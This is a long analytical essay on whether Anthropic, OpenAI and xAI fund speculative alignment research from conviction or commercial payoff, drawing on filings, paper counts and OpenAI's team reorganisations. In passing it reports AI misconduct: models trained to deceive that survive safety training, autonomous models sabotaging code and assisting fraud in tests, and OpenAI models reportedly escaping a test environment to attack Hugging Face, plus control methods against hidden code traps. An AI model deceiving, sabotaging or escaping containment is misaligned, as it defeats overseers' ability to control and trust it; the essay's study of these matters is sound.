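Some critics think the commercial aim was there all along. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, describes Anthropic as dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She also thinks its policies have focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the ordinary errors and misuse of current chatbots. Her second criticism is in some tension with her first, because if Anthropic had wanted only to impress customers, the errors they meet every day would have been a more obvious place to start. However, nobody can yet check whether the company has dealt with distant dangers, which makes them useful for marketing too.

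Others accept that Anthropic's leaders are sincere but object that they are building dangerous technology. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

Anthropic replies that revenue serves the mission. It argued in 2023 that the most serious problems might appear only in models close to human ability, and that methods such as debate work only on large models. On this view, safety researchers need frontier models, which are expensive. Amodei adds that a company can raise the industry's standards only if it is at the frontier. The position is coherent, and he held a version of it before there was much revenue to defend.

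The argument that revenue funds the mission can justify almost any profitable decision. Releasing a model early, signing a large contract and hurrying to catch up with a rival all pay for research. The argument is meaningful only if there is some point at which the leaders stop earning and spend the money on the mission, or give some of it up. The Pentagon dispute and the Mythos delay suggest that there is such a point, at least for decisions about who may use a model and when.

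Applying this to research budgets requires another assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that the Mythos delay cost Anthropic $1 billion and that its leaders expected it to save everyone else $50 billion in damage from cyberattacks. Accepting that trade would imply that they value a dollar of benefit to others at two cents or more, a weight of at least 0.02. The slightly altruistic leaders in the earlier example needed a weight of only 0.0036 to approve a $200 million alignment programme, so leaders with a weight of 0.02 would easily approve it. But if the delay also saved Anthropic $900 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the net sacrifice was $100 million and the implied weight falls to at least 0.002, which is not enough to be sure that they would fund the programme.

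Amodei wrote in September that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time were too weak. He regards current models as an almost endless source of insight. A leader who believes this should expect each dollar of alignment research to yield more now than in 2023, and should want to spend more on it even if his values have not changed.

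Amodei did promise in the same essay to "redouble efforts" on safety and alignment. He also wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI's risks, addressing them and informing the public about them. That fraction includes safeguards, risk reports and public information as well as research, so it could stay the same while speculative alignment research shrank to almost nothing. Anthropic would not make such a cut for lack of cash. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion on hand before it sold any shares to the public. Chips and researchers are scarcer, and its product teams also want them.

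## What spending and publication records show

Product teams and alignment researchers compete for the same chips, so a yearly breakdown of how a company divided them would be the best record of its priorities. Company accounts are much less detailed. Papers are easier to count, and researchers have sorted hundreds of them by topic, but a paper's topic is only indirect evidence of what the work cost and why a company funded it.

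### What the accounts show

Anthropic's filings for its share offering made many of its costs public. Sacra, a firm that analyses technology companies, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and $18.8 billion in the first nine months. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, gives $7.3 billion for all of 2025, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion. Neither breakdown separates safety from other research. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total R&D expense, but not what the research was for.

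The compute figure also combines spending on research with the cost of serving customers. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. The drop could reflect a smaller share of chips going to research or a large increase in paying customers.

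Other companies' accounts are no more helpful. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports on a group in which Google DeepMind is one of many parts. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, though Parekh expects it to do so next year. In 2023 it pledged a fifth of its computing power to alignment research, but the pledge doesn't show how much was actually used.

Alignment spending can also rise while its share of total spending falls. The $200 million programme in the earlier worked example would have equalled 2.7% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill in 2025, but only about 0.5% at the rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026. To keep its share, the programme would have had to grow more than fivefold in under two years. A company could therefore truthfully say it had doubled its alignment budget even as alignment became a much smaller share of its spending.

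The cost of giving chips to researchers also varies from quarter to quarter. Almazora reports that Anthropic must pay for about 80% of the $518 billion of computing listed in its draft filing, even if it doesn't use it. If customers leave some of those chips idle, lending them to an alignment team costs the company almost nothing. In the third quarter of 2026, however, Anthropic was short of chips and paid $5 billion for short-term computing at higher prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames that bill for turning the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a loss. Letting an alignment team keep all its chips would have cost the company much more in that quarter.

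Besides expensive chips, the quarter's costs included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching charitable donations, according to Sacra. Without those charges, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion instead of a loss. Shareholders bear the cost of these gifts, so Anthropic is willing to spend on things that bring in no revenue. But the gifts take no chips from product teams, and the charge does not show how much of the money will reach alignment researchers.

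### Counting papers by topic

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and an online archive of research papers, then assigned each paper to the topic that fitted it best. They covered "safe AI development", which is broader than alignment because it includes preventing deliberate misuse.

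They also asked what a company might gain from researching each topic, such as a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or more useful models. They left out the values of leaders and employees, partly because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice between topics. Their judgements are therefore a rough forecast of what companies would study if companies cared only about payoff.

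| Topic | Papers | Would it make products more useful? | Other commercial reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Yes, especially methods already in use | Fewer offensive or illegal answers |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its internal numbers) | 19 | Indirectly | Hiring; possible rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Yes, in high-stakes uses | Fewer embarrassing failures; safety rules |
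| Safety evaluations | 9 | Somewhat | Satisfying regulators and reassuring the public |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | No, and it might limit them | Weak |
| Honest AI | 3 | Yes | A name for reliability |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's way of building AI) | 2 | Unlikely | Weak |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Hardly | Privacy law; fewer leaks |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave) | 1 | Hardly | Weak, with a risk of alarm, regulation and lawsuits |
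| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Yes, as such systems spread | Weak, because blame is hard to assign |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Only by allowing more uses | Weak |

The same people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so knowing that a topic was popular may have made it easier for them to think of commercial reasons for it.

A larger count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), started from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. It added Meta and Microsoft to the three companies and compared all five with six American universities. A keyword search and then an AI model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

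Because many papers have authors from several institutions, Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half a paper. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. Google DeepMind had 969 papers of all kinds, OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic had 62. OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals are so small that a handful of researchers could noticeably change either company's apparent priorities.

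The companies focused increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release, and published less and less on bias. Only 4% of their papers covered areas of actual use that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers.

The study's definition of alignment covers making a model "functional, helpful, and harmless" as well as stopping it from deceiving people or seeking power. A paper on politer chatbots and a paper on a model that plots against its developers would both count. Growth in the category could therefore come entirely from product work, rather than from a move from present problems to speculative ones.

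### Which topics attract the research

If AI companies fund alignment research for its expected payoff, the work should be concentrated on topics that help their products. Topics with no commercial use should keep their share of the research as a company grows if its leaders fund it out of conviction.

In the 2024 count, 69 of the 80 papers were on the four largest topics, all of which had some commercial use. Six papers, or about 8%, were on power-seeking, safety by design or model organisms, which had little commercial appeal.

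That 8% share depends on counting interpretability as commercial research. If it is counted as noncommercial, the share rises to 31%. Delaney and colleagues thought that understanding models better could make them easier to improve, but they described the benefit as indirect and could not say which improvements would follow. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, though the study gives the total as 19 in one place and 17 in another. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's large share may reflect its own values and history more than incentives common to all the companies.

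Human feedback research is also mixed, since some of it was already in products by 2024 and some was years from use. If, say, ten of the 31 papers were years from use, the share of research without a customer would reach 44%. The 80 papers can therefore support either explanation, depending on how one sorts two topics.

### Human feedback and models built to deceive

Two topics from opposite ends of the table show what this kind of evidence can establish.

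Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, but it pays off so quickly for a company that sells chatbots that leaders would fund it whether they were deeply worried about future models or had no concern for other people. The 31 papers are what one would expect if leaders fund research for its payoff, but they do not count against the view that leaders act from conviction.

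The methods in this topic that are further from commercial use are a better test of companies' motives. In one, AI systems debate each other and a human judges. In another, a person works with many copies of a trusted AI system, and developers train a stronger system to imitate the whole team. They then repeat the process with copies of the stronger system, hoping that each generation will be more capable and still do what people want. Neither method was ready for products in 2024. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that were ready, because the payoff would be sooner and more likely. If papers on debate had kept pace with papers on ordinary human feedback after ChatGPT became a large business, that would be evidence for conviction. A single total of 31 papers cannot show whether they did.

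In model organisms research, AI researchers deliberately build a simple model with a fault that they fear in later ones, then test whether safety methods remove it. The name comes from biology, where researchers study mice when experiments on people would be too dangerous. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2024 example in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and others trained models to be deceptive. The models generally stayed deceptive after safety training.

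A purely commercial manager would have several reasons to avoid such a project. News that a company has built a deceptive model may frighten people who do not understand why it was built. Regulators may treat the result as grounds for new rules. If a product later deceives someone, the research could help a court find that the company knew of the danger and was negligent. In the funding model, these are negative side returns. The research would also do little to improve products, because the models studied are simpler than the ones on sale.

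Payoff as most managers would calculate it therefore poorly explains why Anthropic pioneered this work, and its leaders' beliefs explain it better. A selfish leader who expected deceptive models within a few years would want to know early whether the company's safety training could fix them, but could have kept the answer private. By publishing it, Anthropic told competitors, regulators and the public that a standard remedy might fail, which is more like what a leader who valued other people's safety would do. Anthropic may also have hoped to impress researchers it wanted to hire, though that hardly seems enough to outweigh the legal risk.

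This evidence comes from what one company chose to publish, and the count adds very little to it. One paper out of 80 is about 1%, and a second would have doubled the topic's share. Testing whether a topic keeps its share also requires counts from at least two dates. Suppose a company publishes 20 safety papers in one year, two of them on topics with no customer, and 60 safety papers three years later. Six of the later papers would be on those topics if they kept their share, and two if the company merely kept the same small team. A count of four would not settle which had happened.

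Anthropic still publicises bad behaviour by its own models. According to Almazora, Anthropic's researchers have found in controlled tests that increasingly autonomous models can sabotage code and assist fraud. These results are weaker evidence of conviction than the 2024 work, because by 2026 businesses were letting Anthropic's models write and run code and had an obvious interest in such tests.

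### Why published work is a biased sample

A company chooses what to publish as well as what to study. It might run 80 research projects to improve its products and 20 on speculative problems. If it publishes a tenth of the first group and half of the second, outsiders will see eight product papers and ten speculative ones. More than half of its published work will be speculative, although four-fifths of its projects were meant to improve products.

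Companies have good reasons to publish in this lopsided way. Publishing a method that makes a chatbot more reliable would help competitors, and publishing evidence that a chatbot already on sale has harmed someone could help people sue. Strauss and colleagues argue that such incentives discourage companies from studying the harms of products in use, or at least from publicising what they find. They also blame a philosophy of existential risk, which directs researchers towards unlikely catastrophes. On their account, both this philosophy and the wish to protect sales lead companies to publish many laboratory tests and little evidence about customers.

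This makes the scarcity of papers on medicine or finance hard to interpret. Customers in those fields care a great deal about errors, so a company that wanted their business would study those errors, but it may well have kept the work private.

Secrecy also affects some topics more than others. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, while robustness research can show attackers how to get past a model's defences. The gap between 19 papers on interpretability and ten on robustness may therefore reflect what companies choose to publish more than how much work they do on each topic.

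Between 2023 and 2024 the number of public papers on generative AI fell, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues mention a report that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, and also link the fall to its move from pure research towards Google's Gemini models. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no products to protect. Some of the decline may come from gaps or delays in the database of papers.

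A count can miss even published work. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on safety when several AI systems interact, though they knew of Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well AI systems cooperate. The papers on Melting Pot did not meet their search criteria, which required certain words in the title and a first author at the company. They also corrected an early version of the study after errors in their code left out relevant papers.

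Citation counts give more weight to influential papers but have their own gaps. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations for all its work on generative AI. Their data omit citations of the paper by Ouyang and colleagues on human feedback, which alone had about 13,000. Including these would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters, and all of the increase would have come from alignment research with an immediate commercial use.

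### Labels, and topics that find a customer later

A team may also describe a product improvement as alignment research to look responsible, or describe alignment research as a product improvement when competing for chips. Either description can be honest, since Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between making a model safer and making it more capable. They sorted papers mainly by title and abstract, where researchers say what they want their work to be known for.

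Some topics also gain commercial uses after the research has begun. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on honesty, which would make models more useful in medicine and finance. They thought safety among several AI systems would matter more to companies as models began to act on their own. They also expected more work on control, meaning methods for making a model safe to use even if it is misaligned, provided outside researchers first showed it was promising. In one such method, a weaker but trusted model checks a stronger model's code for hidden traps. A company whose models write much of its own code now has a use for this check.

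Any growth in research on control since 2024 could therefore reflect its new value to the business. The earliest work on a topic, done before it had a customer, is the best evidence of motive, but counts are least reliable for this work because the numbers are small.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets someone verify which model produced an answer without seeing the model's internal numbers. According to Sacra, Anthropic made the code public and has no plans to use it. FlashProve is a recent example of safety-related work that is not tied to a product, though it is not strictly alignment research. If a bank later paid for proof that its answers came from the model it had approved, anyone counting papers would probably list FlashProve as product research.

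## What happened to alignment research at OpenAI when its leaders changed

OpenAI's history is better evidence than counts of papers, which do not show who protected a line of research inside a company or what happened to it when that person left. People who led OpenAI's safety work left in 2020 and 2021 and again in 2024, and the company has reorganised the work several times since. Each change allows a before-and-after comparison, which has to cover the team, the people in it, their computing power and their published work separately because these did not always change together.

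Sam Altman was chief executive throughout, apart from a few days in November 2023. The comparisons therefore test how much research leaders and directors mattered under him, not what a different chief executive would have done.

### After Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei had a safety team at OpenAI until he and the colleagues who founded Anthropic left. According to *OpenAI is nothing without its people*, an October 2024 article from the newsletter Obsolete, the group had reportedly tried to push Altman out over safety concerns, though Anthropic disputes this. Altman remained chief executive, and OpenAI lost several people with strong convictions about dangerous AI.

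Seven people at OpenAI wrote a 2019 paper on the policy implications of GPT-2, an early language model. Three of them later co-founded Anthropic. By late October 2024, only one of the other four, Alec Radford, was staying at OpenAI, though five years had passed and start-ups lose people quickly anyway.

OpenAI built a new alignment team under Jan Leike. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) lists its three lines of work as training models on human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other models, and training them to do alignment research. Human feedback soon had a commercial use, while automated alignment research was still far off.

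OpenAI did not publish the team's share of computing power, but the team's best-known project, tuning GPT-3 on human feedback, needed little. The team also published a 2022 research plan, *Our approach to alignment research*. In it, OpenAI wrote that existing ideas, pushed as far as possible, would probably be enough to build AI that could substantially advance alignment research itself, and promised to share its alignment research openly when that was safe.

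Alignment research at OpenAI therefore did not depend on the people who founded Anthropic. Payoff explains much of what followed, because human feedback improved the product OpenAI was selling. Even the plan to automate this research had commercial potential, since a system that could do alignment research could probably do other AI research too. But Ilya Sutskever, who would soon make superintelligence alignment his main research focus, was still chief scientist. The episode supports payoff as the explanation for work close to products, but it is a poor test for the more speculative work because a leader who cared about that work had stayed.

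### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI put Sutskever and Leike in charge of a new team, Superalignment, and most of Leike's existing team joined it. The goal, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on aligning superintelligence. The team would use AI to help supervise models on tasks people could not judge. It would search the resulting models for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in their internal workings. It would also train misaligned models to check that its methods could catch them.

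OpenAI described Superalignment as an addition to its work on the safety of ChatGPT and other current models, so it is the clearest case of speculative alignment research in the company's history.

OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", but the wording left the amount unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, quotes a source who said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the last.

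The promise also covered only chips "secured to date", not any that OpenAI obtained later. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips for 100 units of computing a year, and that it gave the project 5 units a year. If its total then doubled every year, the project's share would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth, and OpenAI could still say that, on one reading, it had kept its promise. OpenAI had also promised the chips to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to work on, so it could have counted computing used outside Superalignment.

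A company can benefit from a pledge like this before spending anything on it. OpenAI ended the announcement by asking machine learning experts to apply for jobs, so the pledge could help it hire people before it had to provide the chips. Managers who cared only about payoff might announce a generous programme and then withhold the resources, although recruits would trust their next promise less.

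In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) argues that OpenAI was probably not just pretending to worry about the danger, because companies do not normally attract customers by telling them that a product might kill them. This is a good reply to the claim that the warnings were advertising for ChatGPT. It is weaker if the warnings were meant to attract researchers, since many of the best candidates for an alignment team were already worried about superintelligence.

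### The board crisis and the end of the team

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman was telling it, and that he had resisted oversight (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Neither complaint was about the alignment budget.

After most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, lost his seat on the board, and two independent directors resigned. OpenAI had the same chief executive, but control of the company had changed because most of the directors who had been willing to remove him were gone. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

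Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 but never returned to work. Kahn's sources said that after November he had no access to Superalignment's work and did not direct it. They also said that nobody else on the team had enough influence inside OpenAI to win arguments about chips.

By then the team was short of chips, or soon would be. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra, called "flex" compute, in between. Executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

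Five of the sources said the shortage had become worse after the board crisis, while another said it had troubled the team from the start. Either way, OpenAI was refusing the requests before Leike resigned and Sutskever formally left in May 2024, so their departures cannot have caused the refusals. If anything, the shortage helped cause Leike's departure. When he resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities.

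In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. But a source told Kahn that the lack of chips had held back more ambitious ideas.

After Leike left, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Some of the team's work continued, including the paper on training GPT-4 to criticise code.

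Many of the people left anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April 2024, estimated in August that about 16 of the company's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated protest. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among those who left. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company and made his estimate from outside it, but OpenAI did not offer a different figure. He also said that some Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

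Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from 770 employees at the time of the board crisis to about 1,700 by October 2024. By Kokotajlo's numbers, AGI safety staff fell from roughly 4% of the company to 1%. If none of them had left, their share would still have fallen to less than 2%, so more than two-thirds of the drop came from the company's growth and the rest from resignations.

### Sutskever's influence and the demand for chips

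The order of events suggests that Superalignment suffered because Sutskever lost his influence, but OpenAI's products were also competing for the same chips. In the earlier worked example of a $200 million programme, even a leader who expected to need the research before long gave it up when product teams could earn twice as much from the chips. OpenAI could therefore have refused the team's requests without any change in Altman's view of the danger.

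Comparing Superalignment with OpenAI's other research teams would help to separate the effect of a general chip shortage from that of Sutskever's loss of influence. Suppose executives refused 50% of Superalignment's requests for extra chips before the board crisis and 80% afterwards. If the refusal rate for other research teams rose from 50% to 75%, a general shortage would account for most of the change, and Sutskever's loss of influence would explain at most the remaining five percentage points. If the rate for other teams stayed at 50%, the whole 30-point rise would need an explanation specific to Superalignment. OpenAI has not published such figures, and Kahn's sources spoke only about their own team.

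Salib considers whether the team had become obsolete, because OpenAI had either solved the problem or concluded that it would never build a dangerous system. He rejects this because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable, and had no need to defend an obsolete team. OpenAI might also have honestly changed its mind about the risk, but Salib thinks that closing the team after ten months would still have been irresponsible. That leaves him with the possibilities that OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or had never meant what it said.

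But OpenAI's leaders could have taken the danger seriously and still doubted that this team's research would reduce it. Altman signed a public statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, with a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn describes their plan as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to later ones. In terms of the funding model, they may have agreed with Leike about the chance of needing the research (q) but disagreed about its chance of success (p).

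On balance, this episode favours the explanation that leaders fund this research out of conviction. Most of the sources say the chip shortage worsened around the time Sutskever, the team's main protector, lost his power, and the remaining executives said soon afterwards that they preferred a different kind of safety work. Both would be expected if the programme depended on Sutskever's belief in it. But if the dissenting source is right that the refusals began earlier, even a convinced chief scientist with a seat on the board could not get the team its chips while product teams wanted them.

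### The teams OpenAI reorganised next

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since Superalignment closed. In the first change, in July 2024, it removed Aleksander Madry from a senior safety role and gave his safety duties to another team. The teams affected by these later changes did different work from Superalignment, though critics often list the changes together with its closure.

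| Team | Main work | Speculative alignment research? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment team under Leike, until July 2023 | Human feedback, AI help with evaluation, automated alignment research | Partly |
| Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024 | Controlling systems more capable than people | Yes |
| AGI Readiness, until October 2024 | Policy advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | No |
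| Mission Alignment, September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | No |
| Safety Systems, under a joint head of research and safety since July 2026 | Training and testing models for release | Partly, but mostly current models |
| Preparedness, status disputed since August 2026 | Testing for catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | Mostly no |

The AGI Readiness team ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. He told colleagues, in a message reproduced in *OpenAI is nothing without its people*, that the team's economists would move under OpenAI's chief economist and the other members would join various teams. Some projects went to Mission Alignment. Campbell, who was on the team, could have looked for another job at OpenAI but left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. According to The Mendocino Voice, she testified that Superalignment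 also ended in late 2024, but Fortune had reported its end in May of that year.

Brundage said he left OpenAI partly because its restrictions on publishing had become too much for him, though he thought it reasonable for a company to limit what its researchers publish. OpenAI offered to support his independent work. There are no reports of a dispute over chips, and a policy team would not need many.

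OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite its name, the group was not an alignment team, though the technology news site TNW calls it Superalignment's successor in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. OpenAI had moved the group's seven employees to other teams by February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and has since left the company. *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reports that Achiam was one of several witnesses in Musk's lawsuit who disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit.

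The closure of these two teams is therefore weak evidence about speculative alignment research, since OpenAI could have closed both while doubling its alignment budget. It does suggest that OpenAI's leaders saw little value in separate groups that advised on the mission but did not build or test models.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain temporarily replaced Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems, who had overseen alignment work and tests for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Chen's reasoning favours the payoff explanation, because it justifies safety research by its role in releasing models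 and would give little reason to fund a project that no launch needs.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. This came weeks after its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle these risks by subject, so they disagree mainly about whether a team divided in this way still exists.

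Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, which is closer to speculative research than his old job was. There are no reports of how many chips the work had before the change or has now. TNW's case for spreading the work out is that a central team can file warnings and forget them, while experts who sit with engineers can act on them. The case against is that nobody may now see all the risks together or have the standing to stop a launch.

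OpenAI was also preparing for a share offering, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. If the reorganisation was part of that effort, it fits the payoff explanation, because the team's work did not clearly help the business. Yet in early August OpenAI slowed the development of its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company called critical. A company that has to delay a product over its dangers has a commercial reason to keep people who can measure and reduce them. The delay therefore supports the payoff explanation, but it concerns testing present models much more than speculative alignment. OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers that October, described in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, raises separate questions about how staff influence a company.

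### What OpenAI has published since mid-2024

OpenAI appears to have continued speculative alignment research after Superalignment, since it started a blog for alignment research in late 2025. The first post, *Hello World*, says that the company has dedicated research teams for alignment and safety and is hiring for them. It lists aims that include making sure models, particularly those capable of recursive self-improvement, stay controllable and follow people's intentions. OpenAI added that such research could help the whole field decide whether to slow down.

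An OpenAI researcher who had joined the alignment team that January wrote in *Announcing*, a post introducing a new blog, that there was more safety research inside the company than they had expected. The researcher said there was nowhere to publish much of it because it was too short or informal for OpenAI's main website. This explanation is believable, though an employee promoting a new blog has a reason to make the work sound plentiful. It implies that outsiders who counted only formal papers after 2024 would have underestimated how much research continued.

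Kokotajlo gave a less innocent reason why research might go unpublished. He said in 2024 that people who tried to publish on the risks of AGI had felt a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to release. On his account, too, publications would understate the research, especially findings that made the company look bad. The blog may have made it easier to publish technical notes but not embarrassing results.

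Some of the research has clearly moved towards products. Scalable oversight was part of Superalignment's agenda in 2023, and the team's critic research later shaped OpenAI's automatic code reviewer. In late November 2026, the front page of OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* featured a method for choosing which data to examine when testing a model's safety in conversations. It also featured Jakub Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind*, about keeping much more capable AI aligned.

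OpenAI's general safety page, *Safety*, had a similar mixture but focused more on the present. It listed nine posts between 7 October and 9 November 2026. Most were about current models and their users, including posts on a cybersecurity model and new protections for teenagers. One explained how OpenAI detects misalignment in its frontier models, but the company had labelled it "security", so anyone counting alignment posts by label would have missed it.

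A month of headlines is too little to establish a trend, and this page exists partly to reassure customers. Any shift towards present products would also be hard to interpret, because the models have changed. Research on AI that escapes its supervisors was speculative in 2023, but by 2026 OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment, so a team could have studied the same subject for three years and ended up working on a present product.

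OpenAI's publications are good evidence that alignment research outlived the Superalignment team, but weaker evidence that it would survive under leaders without convictions about it. Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, writes about machines more intelligent than people with much the same seriousness. The research that continued under him may depend on his beliefs as much as Superalignment depended on Sutskever's.

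## Comparing companies whose leaders and incentives differ

OpenAI kept the same chief executive and main product while its research leaders came and went. Frontier companies differ from one another much more than OpenAI changed during that time. Their leaders range from people who have warned of disaster for years to people who have dismissed the idea. Some leaders can overrule everyone else in their company, and some companies earn far more than others from customers who want well-behaved models. Comparing the companies may show which of these differences goes with a lasting programme of speculative alignment research.

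A programme counts as lasting here if the company has produced speculative alignment research for at least three years. If a leader has long warned about the dangers of AI and controls a company that builds it, but the company has no programme, stated conviction is not enough to produce one. Conviction is not necessary if a programme lasts under leaders who think the danger is imaginary. In either case, conviction might still make a programme more likely.

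### Musk's warnings and xAI's record

Elon Musk has warned about AI for longer than most leaders of frontier companies. In 2017 he wrote on Twitter that it posed "vastly more risk than North Korea" (Fortune, 2023), and he later called for a pause in development. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said he wanted to build a "good AGI" whose purpose was to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). The company's website named Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. Musk had firm control of xAI, which later dropped its benefit corporation status. If a leader's stated conviction and control were enough to get alignment research funded, xAI should have had an alignment programme from the start.

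xAI has published little safety research. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) contrasted the July release with Musk's remark that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In August xAI published a risk management framework and a description of Grok 4's safety tests. The framework covers loss of control, which xAI measures partly with MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise reports as true. xAI aimed for a dishonesty rate below 50%, which is a lenient standard for a current model. Measuring that rate is also different from studying how to supervise a much more capable model. xAI appears to have published nothing comparable to OpenAI's experiments with weak models supervising strong ones, or to Anthropic's work on models trained to deceive.

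xAI often uses the word "safety" for work other than alignment research. Its undated job advertisement *Manager, Safety Operations* mentions minimising existential risks, but the duties are mostly enforcing content rules and handling appeals. The company was still hiring for this kind of work in July 2026, as xAI's *Quality Program Lead, X Safety* (2026) shows.

In February 2026 two former xAI employees spoke anonymously to The Verge, a technology news site. One called safety a "dead org at xAI", and the other said that neither the chatbot nor the image generator had any. The second also said that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. In *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*, Tangermann connects their complaints with the nonconsensual sexual images of women and children that Grok had produced.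 According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one of the two said that many colleagues had grown disillusioned for the same reasons.

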